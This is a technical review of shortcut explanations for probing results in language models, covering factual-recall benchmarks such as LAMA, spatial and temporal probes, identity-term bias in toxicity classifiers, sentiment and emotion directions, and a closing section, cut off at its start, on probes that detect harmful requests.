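Suppose a test asks for the birthplaces of 1,000 people. Paris is the answer for 600 of them, and the other 400 were born in 100 different cities, four in each. A system that always answers "Paris" scores 60% without using the names.

Now take a model that knows a share k of the birthplaces and answers "Paris" for everyone else. If the people it knows about are a random sample, then

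score = k + (1 − k) · 0.6

A model that guesses needs to know only 25% of the birthplaces (k = 0.25) to score 70%, while one that never guessed would have to know 70% of them.

Balancing the answers separates the two models' scores. If the test keeps only four people from each of the 101 cities, always guessing the same city gets 4 out of 404 right, or 1%. The model that knows a quarter of the birthplaces drops from 70% to about 26%, although its knowledge has not changed. The model that never guesses still scores about 70%.

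Some relations in LAMA are just as lopsided. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, note that French is the answer for 60% of the native-language relation and Antarctica for 72% of the continent relation. With hand-written templates, BERT-base scores 72.2% on native languages but only 25.4% on continents, far below the score from always guessing "Antarctica". The model has no information about how many of the dataset's places are in Antarctica. A score below the constant guess therefore doesn't rule out some knowledge of the facts, and guessing may still account for much of a higher score.

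### Answers in the name

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report in *E-BERT* that BERT correctly gave French as the language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer makes the first less impressive as evidence of factual recall. BERT also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

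To measure how much such names help, they made a filtered version of LAMA, called LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), using two rules:

1. Delete a question if its answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch is produced by [blank]". This removes 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For questions about people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages, ask BERT about each part of the name separately, for example with "Jean is a common name in the following language: [blank]". Delete the question if the right answer is among BERT's top three for any part. This removes 58% of the questions about native languages.

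BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first rule and to 20.2% after both. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

Another result suggests that the remaining questions are not simply harder. Poerner and colleagues also replaced the name in BERT's input with a vector for the person or thing itself, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. This version had no access to the name, and its score barely changed, from 29.1% on all the questions to 28.2% on the remaining ones.

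The second rule is somewhat unfair to BERT because it deletes questions based on BERT's associations. It removes the question about Jean Marais even if BERT has learned about him in particular. But other models lose as much. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT's score on the Wikidata questions drops from 32.5% to 23.3% and RoBERTa's from 24.7% to 17.0%, a slightly larger relative drop. Zhong and colleagues report that the constant guess scores 23.8% on the filtered Wikidata questions, compared with 21.8% for BERT-base with hand-written frames.

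A name cue is arguably real knowledge. BERT has learned from text that Ceccaldi is an Italian-sounding name, and a person who had never heard of the actor would sensibly guess Italian too. Product names often include the manufacturer, and a system that ignored the first word of "Porsche Cayenne" would do worse. These answers are good evidence that BERT knows how names go with languages and companies, but weak evidence that it knows facts about individuals, and a user who relies on it for such facts will get wrong answers about people whose names are misleading. According to Poerner and colleagues, the original LAMA can't distinguish a model that reasons well about names from one that has memorized many facts.

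### The frame without a subject

A template can suggest an answer even without a subject. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave templates with two gaps, such as "[blank] was born in [blank]", to BERT-large and recorded its probabilities for the second gap. They compared these with the distribution of the model's answers when the subjects were present. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, for hand-written templates and for two kinds of automatically found ones.

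The comparison used a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA and is similar in size. In WIKI-UNI, every answer to a relation occurs equally often, so a model that answered correctly would spread its answers evenly. BERT instead answered much as it had on LAMA. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between its answers on the two datasets was above 0.8. The table gives averages over relations, in percent.

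| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the most frequent correct answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Facts covered by the five most frequent correct answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Facts covered by BERT's five most frequent answers | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| BERT's score | 30.4 | 16.5 |

Cao and colleagues call this guided guessing, meaning that the frame determines the likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence. They conclude that earlier scores mostly measured how well the frames happened to fit LAMA's answers.

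The results are evidence that the frame strongly influences BERT's answers, but they reflect less badly on BERT than this conclusion suggests. A constant guess can score at most 22.0% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT's margin over it grows from about 8 points on LAMA to 15 on WIKI-UNI. This margin must come from the subjects, although much of it may be due to names that hint at the answer. Balancing the answers also brings in rarer ones, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT does better on answers that occur often in its training text. Some of the drop in BERT's score may therefore be due to harder facts rather than to guesses that no longer work.

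Dufter and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that BERT picks a word of the right type whose vector resembles the subject's. According to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), they compare this to a nearest-neighbour search among static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. This would fit another finding by Petroni and colleagues, that BERT is more accurate when the subject and answer vectors are more similar.

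### Prompts that learn the answers

If LAMA's score is only a lower bound, better frames should raise it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected and reworded frames automatically and raised the score from 31.1% to 39.6%. Some hand-written frames were poor. BERT-base scored 0% on citizenship with "X is [blank] citizen", probably because "Norwegian" fits the frame while the expected answer is "Norway".

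But a frame can also score well because it favours frequent answers. On the task of naming the city where a person worked, Cao and colleagues report that "X used to work in [blank]" scored 11.0%, while "X was born in [blank]" scored 40.3% even though it is about birthplace. They also removed the subject from each frame and compared the distribution of the resulting answers with that of LAMA's correct answers, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence averaged 12.27 for hand-written frames, which scored 30.4%, and 10.27 for the best automatically found frames, which scored 40.4%.

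Zhong and colleagues extended the search with OptiPrompt, which trains a few input vectors directly to make the correct answers likely, instead of choosing words for the frame. The training data are up to 1,000 facts per relation that are not in LAMA. Five vectors for BERT-base contain 3,840 adjustable numbers, so the prompt can learn as much from its training data as many probes can. OptiPrompt reached 48.6% on LAMA.

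Zhong and colleagues showed that training facts can help predict the test answers in LAMA. The usual assumption was that they could not, because knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help predict John Donne's. The researchers tested two simple classifiers that used only the training facts. One always gave the most frequent training answer and scored 17.3%. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, also used the words in the subject's name and scored 24.6%. It scored 62.0% on manufacturers, and for memberships it apparently learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA.

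To find out whether prompts learn these patterns too, they trained them on BERT models that could not know any facts:

- In the random-model control, all of BERT's weights are random.
- In the random-embeddings control, only the input vectors for words are random, so the network keeps its other trained weights but cannot recognize the words.

On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 19.9% with the random model and 50.8% with the trained one. With the random model, almost all of its correct answers were simply the most frequent answer in the training data.

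A prompt can learn more patterns with a trained model than with a random one, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts that BERT knows. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for words instead of vectors, scored 0% with the random model, but with the trained model its prompts for six relations produced the most frequent answer in the training data more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, which included the words "explorers voting municipal", made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position a person held. A natural rewording can have a similar effect. Changing "has the position of [blank]" to "has the position of a [blank]" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

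Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the naive Bayes classifier predicted it, or if a BERT with random embeddings or fully random weights did so after training on the same facts, and as hard otherwise. The table gives the scores of BERT-base in percent.

| Facts | Hand-written | Jiang and colleagues, as tested here | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
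|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the hand-written frames on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. Most of its improvement is therefore on facts that the training data could have supplied. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on hard facts, which is better evidence that it retrieves more knowledge from BERT. The split is approximate, since BERT may have stored an easy fact, and a prompt may rely on a pattern in the hard ones that the three classifiers missed.

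### Reading relations from activations

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, turned from prompts to activations. They took the activation s at the last token of a subject, usually from a middle layer, and replaced the model's remaining computation with a linear map and a constant:

final activation ≈ βWs + b

The model predicts its next word from the final activation. The matrix W measures how much each number in the final activation changes when a number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight example facts. The vector b is the average of what remains, and β is a scaling factor that is the same for every relation. Unlike an ordinary probe, this map is derived from the model's own computation, not trained on labels.

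The dataset has 47 relations, each with a frame such as "X plays the". The faithfulness score is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same first token. Hernandez and colleagues counted only facts that the model answered correctly. For the language model GPT-J, that left 4,652 of the 9,696 facts about people, places and companies. Judging by the LAMA results, the remaining facts probably include many names that hint at the answer and many frequent answers.

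On GPT-J, the maps scored 0.59 on average. Setting β to 0 removes the subject from the formula, so every subject of a relation gets the same answer, and the average falls to 0.17. The maps therefore do much more than repeat one answer. But always guessing the most frequent answer might score higher than 0.17, since b was not chosen to produce that answer.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, made the stricter comparison for maps they trained on correct answers. On new subjects from 79 relations, the maps averaged 0.42, while always giving the most frequent answer averaged 0.30. The maps did better on 49 relations, equally well on 8 and worse on 22. To save space, the maps share most of their weights across relations, which may have lowered their accuracy.

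Rewording the frames made little difference. Hernandez and colleagues got scores between 0.84 and 0.87 with four versions of the frame for capitals, including a question, and between 0.41 and 0.46 with three versions for occupations. They estimated a new map for each wording, so this mainly shows that the method does not depend on finding one particular frame. Maps estimated with a frame also worked about as well on activations from prompts that contained only the subject, which is more informative because the frame cannot have put the answer into those activations.

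The subject's name could still explain the results. To test this, they applied the method to the subject's input vector, before the model had processed it, and the scores were low. They conclude that word identity does not explain the results. However, they read activations at the subject's last token, and if the input vector also comes from that token alone, the baseline leaves out most of a long name. Seven of the relations are meant to capture associations with a name or other cue, such as the religion or birthplace that people connect with a first name, so using the cue is not a shortcut there.

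Hernandez and colleagues also reversed the maps to edit activations, for example to make GPT-J output that Miles Davis plays the guitar. These edits produced the chosen answer 81% of the time on average, so the model uses the information that the maps extract. The edits don't show whether the model derived that information from the name or from a memorized fact.

A map that works for one relation may not be specific to it. Christ and colleagues applied each map to the subjects of every other relation and found blocks of relations whose maps are almost interchangeable. They found the same block pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. The three maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait each scored around 0.65 on the others' subjects. A map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because "largest" begins with the same token as "large".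 They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as a country or a gender.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different frame in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They trained a readout on Olmo-3-7B to predict the model's continuations of the neutral frame "X is known for", where X is a person or country. They then measured how highly this readout, which had no information about any particular relation, ranked each relation's correct answers. Across 28 relations, that ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. How well a linear map works thus seems to depend largely on what the subject's activation already contains, whichever relation the frame expresses.

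### Places and dates

Some facts are numbers, such as a city's latitude or the year of a person's death. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2 and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each name. They report R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

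R² = 1 − (probe's squared errors) / (squared errors of the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, a value of about 0 means that the probe does no better than the constant guess, and a negative value means that it does worse. With the largest Llama 2 model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. Asking for the location or date in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

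Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that they could have gotten their result even if the activations indicated only which country a place is in. A linear probe could give each country a weight equal to its average latitude, which would put every place near the middle of its country. The probe would then have learned the coordinates itself, rather than reading them from the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time during training. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true position than the place itself, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in countries the probe had not seen. Leaving out boroughs of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance, but leaving out centuries raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes usually put unseen countries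 in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map in the model, since features for larger regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) compared the same data with static vectors. The GloVe baseline averages the vectors of the words in a name. Wikipedia2Vec has one vector for each Wikipedia article, so it distinguishes places and people that share a name. The table covers only names that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector.

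| Input to the probe | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Averaged word vectors thus account for about half of the variance. The vectors of eastern places tend to be closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these words give a rough indication of longitude, although none of them specifies it on its own.

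Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on places, which is true of R², but their median error is twice as large. R² is based on squared errors, which depend heavily on a few very bad predictions, so it can hide a large difference in typical precision. The article vectors also have an advantage because someone has already identified the right place or person, whereas a language model has to work that out from the name.

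Barenholtz also calculated that always predicting the average position of a place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes achieved. Using the true century to predict year of death gives an R² of almost 1.00. A high R² on these datasets is therefore poor evidence for a detailed map or timeline. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B correlated only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe.

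Leaving out whole continents is a harder test than leaving out countries, because the probe cannot rely on neighbouring countries. Every representation failed this test. On Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas are missing, the probe has few examples from the far west and has to extrapolate. It could still do so correctly if the model encoded longitude exactly linearly, so the failure is evidence against the claim that the model has a single linear map of the world. It does not rule out a map with some other geometry, such as a globe.

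Another result is more favourable to the language models than Barenholtz's summary suggests. He removed from Llama's activations everything that country membership could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its R² for absolute position was close to zero, as expected, but its correlation with position inside each country rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what the static vectors could predict. The activations therefore contain information about where a place lies within its country. The original probe made little use of it because training on raw coordinates mainly favours separating countries.

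## Identity terms and topic words in toxicity and sentiment probes

The name of a group can suggest the answer in tests of toxicity, just as a person's name can in tests of factual recall. Toxicity classifiers detect comments rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, report that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

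### How a group's name comes to predict abuse

The training data were 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each one as toxic or not. Some identity terms were much more common in the toxic comments:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
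| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic, close to the 9.6% in the study's test set. Of 10,000 comments, 1,000 are then toxic, and 30 of those contain "gay". The word occurs in 50 comments altogether, so 60% of the comments with "gay" are toxic. This can happen even if the raters made no mistakes, because people used the word in abuse and the data contain few neutral comments with it.

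To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity terms into the same frames. Some frames were neutral ("I am a [term] person, ask me anything") and others toxic ("I hate all [term]"). This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t, they compared the false positive rate (FPR), the share of neutral sentences that the classifier flags, with the rate for all terms together, and added up the gaps:

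total gap = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The gaps for all the terms added up to 74.1 for the original classifier. This total fell to 52.9 after 4,620 neutral passages containing the affected terms were added, but rose to 77.7 when the same number of random passages were added. One classifier could not produce totals this large with 50 terms, so the totals probably cover all ten training runs. In that case, the neutral passages brought the average gap per term down from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11.

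The added passages came from Wikipedia articles. Dixon and colleagues matched them to the comments by length because toxic comments tend to be short, and a classifier might otherwise learn that "gay" is harmless only in long texts. The AUROC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after), so testing on the usual test set alone would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

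### Counting a probe's false positives

The same check works for a probe. Take 1,000 neutral comments, with invented counts:

| Neutral comments | Number | Flagged as toxic | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "gay" | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Without "gay" | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |

The overall rate does not show the sixfold difference. The word "gay" may not explain the whole 25-point gap, since comments that mention gay people may more often discuss insults or quarrels. The researcher can test this by replacing "gay" with "tall" in the same 100 comments. If the probe now flags 12 of them instead of 30, the word accounts for 18 points and the rest of the text for 7.

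An AUROC calculated separately for each term can miss the problem entirely. If "gay" adds the same amount to the score of every comment containing it, the toxic comments among them still rank above the neutral ones. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated groups of comments. The AUROC is 0.93 within each group but only 0.79 for all comments combined, because neutral comments about one group score higher than many toxic comments about the others.

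### How one frame can decide a templated test

Using the same frames for every term makes the terms easy to compare, but the result can depend on a single frame. For example, a test might have ten neutral frames and a probe that flags any score above 0.5. Nine frames normally score 0.10 and the tenth scores 0.48. A term that raises every score by 0.03 pushes only the tenth frame over the threshold, so its false positive rate is 10%. A term that raises every score by 0.35 has the same rate, because the other nine frames reach only 0.45. Without the tenth frame, both rates would be 0%.

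The false positive rate depends on both the bias and how close the frames happen to be to the threshold. Adding more terms makes the test larger without making the frames more varied. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting results for each frame separately and giving the average change in score along with the share of flagged sentences.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents an alternative to template sentences, using a large set of real online comments in which crowd workers marked references to identity. No single template can dominate such a test, but real comments about different groups also differ in topic and tone, so it is harder to attribute a gap between groups to the identity term itself.

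### Keyword sampling and the word "football"

Topic words, like identity terms, can give away the label. At most about 3% of tweets are abusive, so researchers often find enough examples by searching for keywords that tend to turn up abuse. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined the effect of this on a popular dataset of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected in 2016. Many of the tweets were about whether women should be football commentators, and these were often sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the four words most strongly associated with abuse. In a dataset sampled almost at random, the top ten words were nearly all slurs and swear words.

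Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy data and gave it 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. Yet removing 25 topic words from the original data lowered the classifier's F1 only from 80.5 to 74.7. The test tweets came from the same biased collection, so other words could still predict the labels. Writing style could also predict them, because two accounts had written over 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones.

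Testing on other datasets removes many of these cues. The classifier's F1 averaged 58.4 on five other collections, a drop of 22 points. Classifiers trained on four of those collections lost 17 or 18 points, and one trained on the fifth, a set of Facebook posts, lost only 8. Wiegand and colleagues attribute poor transfer to biased sampling, and the Waseem and Hovy data fit that explanation well. But the Facebook posts also came from pages chosen for their topics, so topic sampling doesn't always cause a large drop. The collections come from different websites, which probably lowers transfer for all of them.

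### When a topic word is fair evidence

Wiegand and colleagues picked the 25 words because they judged them unrelated to abuse. Some cases are less clear. If 60% of the comments containing a certain word on a website are toxic, a moderator with little time could sensibly read those comments first. A classifier that uses the word is then correctly using its association with toxicity on that site.

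The objection to treating "gay" as a cue for toxicity is that it harms people who use the word in neutral comments. Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a classifier from unfairness in how it is used. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, gay people will find it harder to talk about their lives there. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, which is unfair to the people who wrote the others.

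Eisenstein's substitution test, which checks whether changing a word would change the label, works in easy cases. For example, replacing "football" with "chess" does not turn an insult into a compliment. The test works less well for a word such as "queer", which can be a slur or a neutral self-description depending on who uses it. Emotional language is another intermediate case, since a comment can be angry without being abusive, such as a complaint about the weather. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) regard negative emotion as an important signal of abuse but argue that a classifier should not treat it as sufficient.

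A cue that is useful to moderators can still be a shortcut in a probe. For example, detecting that a text is about football is not evidence that a network represents toxicity.

### From full classifiers to probes

Dixon and colleagues trained whole neural networks, and Wiegand and colleagues used FastText, which averages word vectors and trains them together with a linear classifier. Training a probe does not change the underlying network, so the error rates from these studies do not directly apply to probes. The cue in the data is still relevant, because it helps any classifier that can detect it, and language models' activations usually make topics and identity terms easy to detect. But a good language model may distinguish hostile from neutral uses of "gay" better than the networks of 2017 did.

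A probe can also inherit bias from the classifier that labels its training data. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains linear probes on the average activation of a model's reply, with labels from an existing toxicity classifier. If that classifier wrongly flags neutral replies about gay people, the probe will learn to flag them too. Test labels from the same classifier would contain the same mistakes, so they would not reveal the problem.

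### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

One might expect a probe to ignore identity terms if the activations encode toxicity perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may not. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that one part of the activation encodes the concept and another part encodes some other feature. The concept part alone is enough to classify every training example correctly.
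2. Many correct probes exist. Training favours the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. (Under mild conditions, the usual training with the sigmoid function approaches this probe if it runs long enough.)
3. Only the nearest examples limit the margin. If the other feature agrees with the label on those examples, giving it some weight moves them away from the boundary.
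4. The remaining examples are further away, so a small weight on the other feature does not bring any of them too close.
5. The probe with the largest margin therefore gives some weight to the other feature.

Four invented comments show the effect. Let p be the strength of the abuse, positive for toxic comments, and let m be 1 if the comment names a group and −1 otherwise.

| Comment | p | m | Score from p alone | Score (p + m)/√2 |
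|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult that names a group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Harsh insult, no group | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Curt but acceptable, no group | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Friendly remark that names a group | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both probes classify all four comments correctly, but the one that also uses m has the larger margin (1.41 instead of 1). Half of the toxic comments and half of the neutral ones name a group, so m does not correlate with toxicity in the dataset. It agrees with the label only on the two borderline comments, but this is enough to increase the margin. For a new neutral comment that names a group and has p = −0.5, the larger-margin probe outputs (−0.5 + 1)/√2 ≈ 0.35 and wrongly flags the comment as toxic, while the other probe classifies it correctly.

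The proof shows that the weight is nonzero but not that it is large, and real activations do not split neatly into two parts. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with RoBERTa. In one, the task was to detect contradictions, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They trained RoBERTa only on examples without these words, so that its vectors would not encode the concept. A probe for negation scored about 50% when negation and contradiction were unrelated in its data. Its accuracy rose as they made the two labels agree more often, because the probe could use contradiction to predict negation.

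To measure this reliance, they compare a probe's accuracy on the examples that break the correlation with that of a clean probe, trained on data where the other feature never varies:

spuriousness = |1 − probe's accuracy / clean probe's accuracy|

A probe that gets 45% of these examples right when a clean one gets 90% has a score of 0.5.

The problem also affects attempts to remove a concept from a network. A common method is to train a probe for the concept, remove the probe's direction from the activations and repeat this several times. Kumar and colleagues applied this method to classifiers that did not use the concept, so their accuracy should have stayed the same. When the concept and the task were correlated in the probe's data, accuracy fell to 50% on contradictions and below 60% on two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race. A drop in accuracy after removal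 is therefore poor evidence that a network used the concept.

### Concept vectors for abuse

A probe also depends on the negative examples in its training data. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, studied which concepts raise a RoBERTa classifier's toxicity score. The standard method trains a linear probe to separate texts about a concept from random texts and uses the probe's weights as the concept's direction. Nejadgholi et al. could not reproduce this method's results, which varied too much with the choice of random texts.

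They therefore built each direction by averaging the activations of five texts drawn from 100 examples of the concept. They then calculated, for 2,000 random tweets, whether a small step in that direction would raise the toxicity score. The table gives the share of tweets whose score would rise, averaged over 1,000 directions per concept. Explicit abuse contains insults or swearing. Recognizing implicit abuse, such as the name "wuhanvirus", requires knowledge of the pandemic.

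| Classifier trained on | COVID-19 as a topic | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit anti-Asian abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| General tweets | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Pandemic tweets about East Asia | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The classifiers trained before the pandemic thus respond to open insults but not to implicit abuse. Even the classifier trained on pandemic tweets does not seem to treat the topic as a sign of abuse. This is probably because its neutral examples include criticism of governments and discussions of prejudice, so the topic occurs under both labels, unlike football in the Waseem and Hovy data.

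The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, though, because directions made from random tweets also scored 0.00. Directions unrelated to toxicity should raise the toxicity score about half of the time on average, so steps towards ordinary tweets evidently lower it. The COVID-19 direction could therefore contain a topic component that raises the toxicity score and still get 0.00, if what it shares with ordinary tweets outweighs that component. Subtracting the average activation of ordinary tweets first would make the control stricter.

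Toxicity probes on newer language models also rely heavily on words. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a few features from the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, largely explain a linear toxicity probe's confidence at every layer. Some of these features respond to derogatory words, which are good evidence of toxicity, but a probe that depends on them may well miss implicit abuse.

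### Sentiment directions from templated reviews

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, generated film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it", filling the blanks with either two positive words or two negative ones. They looked for a direction representing sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) in the activations at the adjective. They used five methods, including a linear probe, the difference between the average positive and negative activations, and a method that trains the direction by its effect on the model's output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

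The adjectives reveal the label, so this agreement does not show that the directions capture more than word sentiment. Tigges and colleagues therefore took the web-text tokens with the most extreme values along each direction and had GPT-4 classify their sentiment in context. GPT-4's labels matched the direction for 78% to 89% of the tokens. But the activations again came from the first layer, where a token's own meaning probably dominates.

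Negation is a better test because it changes the sentiment while leaving the word in place. In phrases such as "You never fail", the value at the negated word changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method, which a detector of single words could not do. However, the test had only 27 examples.

They also used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews, to check whether models use the direction. They swapped the component along it between a positive and a negative phrase. This flipped Pythia-1.4B's answer in 53.5% of cases when the direction came from the method trained on model outputs, 16.8% when it came from the linear probe, and 0.6% when it was random. The probe's direction therefore captured only a small part of what the model uses.

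In the larger Pythia-2.8B, removing the direction from all tokens lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% on reviews the model had originally classified correctly. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must store information from the surrounding text there. That information could still be a rough tally of positive and negative words. Tigges and colleagues also leave open whether they found one universal direction or the common part of several. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this question using pairs of texts that describe the same event but differ in sentiment, so that the event cannot predict the label.

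### Emotion without emotion words

*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that a probe that separates "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence may have detected anger or just the word "furious". *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested this with 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it. One shows grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. Each of eight emotions appears in three topics, and 96 neutral scenes cover the same topics. On six Llama and Gemma models, probes separated emotional from neutral scenes with an AUROC of 1.000. Scores for telling the eight emotions apart were 1% to 7% lower than on texts with emotion words.

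Keeman concludes that the models do more than spot keywords. The results support this for explicit emotion words, but the scenes still contain words such as "urn" that are associated with particular emotions. Keeman's text-only baseline matched words against fixed lists, so it would miss most of these associations.

Barenholtz used a stronger baseline, the average of the static vectors of all the words in a text, and tested it on stories about twelve emotions. The stories were written by a language model told never to name the emotion. On topics absent from training, the baseline distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the vectors. Word associations could therefore still explain a probe's success on texts without emotion words. The two studies use different texts, so comparing their scores does not measure how much Keeman's probes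 improve on such a baseline.

Transfer between datasets is another check. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found that emotion directions from one dataset worked almost as well on others. This makes it less likely that the directions rely on a cue peculiar to one dataset, but words such as "furious" could help on all of them. The results also depended on the prompt. On tweets, a probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% without an instruction and 79% when the prompt asked for the emotion. It scored only 56% with a longer version of the same request, but 75% with a prompt of nearly that length that included worked examples, so length alone does not explain the drop.

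Emotion directions can also respond to tokens other than emotion words. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined where directions for 171 emotions reached their highest values in ordinary documents. The peaks tended to fall on contractions such as "don't" and on tokens from citations or figure references. Only 148 of the 3,420 highest-scoring documents contained the name of the emotion, and even in those the peak usually fell on another token. Random directions produced some of the same peaks, so part of the pattern comes from looking at extreme values in this collection of texts rather than from emotion.

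## Phrasing and trigger words in probes for harmful requests

Developers of language models try to detect requests for help with crimes, weapons or cyberattacks before the model answers them. A probe can do this with little extra computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway, and Google has deployed probes against misuse in its Gemini models. To train a probe, researchers usually take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another. Besides harmfulness, these datasets differ in phrasing and vocabulary. Words such as "bomb" are far more common in the harmful dataset, much as some identity terms are more common in toxic comments.

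Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes learn these differences in wording instead of harmfulness. They withdrew a first version in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure, posted a new one in December, and published the study at a conference in July 2026. The figures below come from the December version.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

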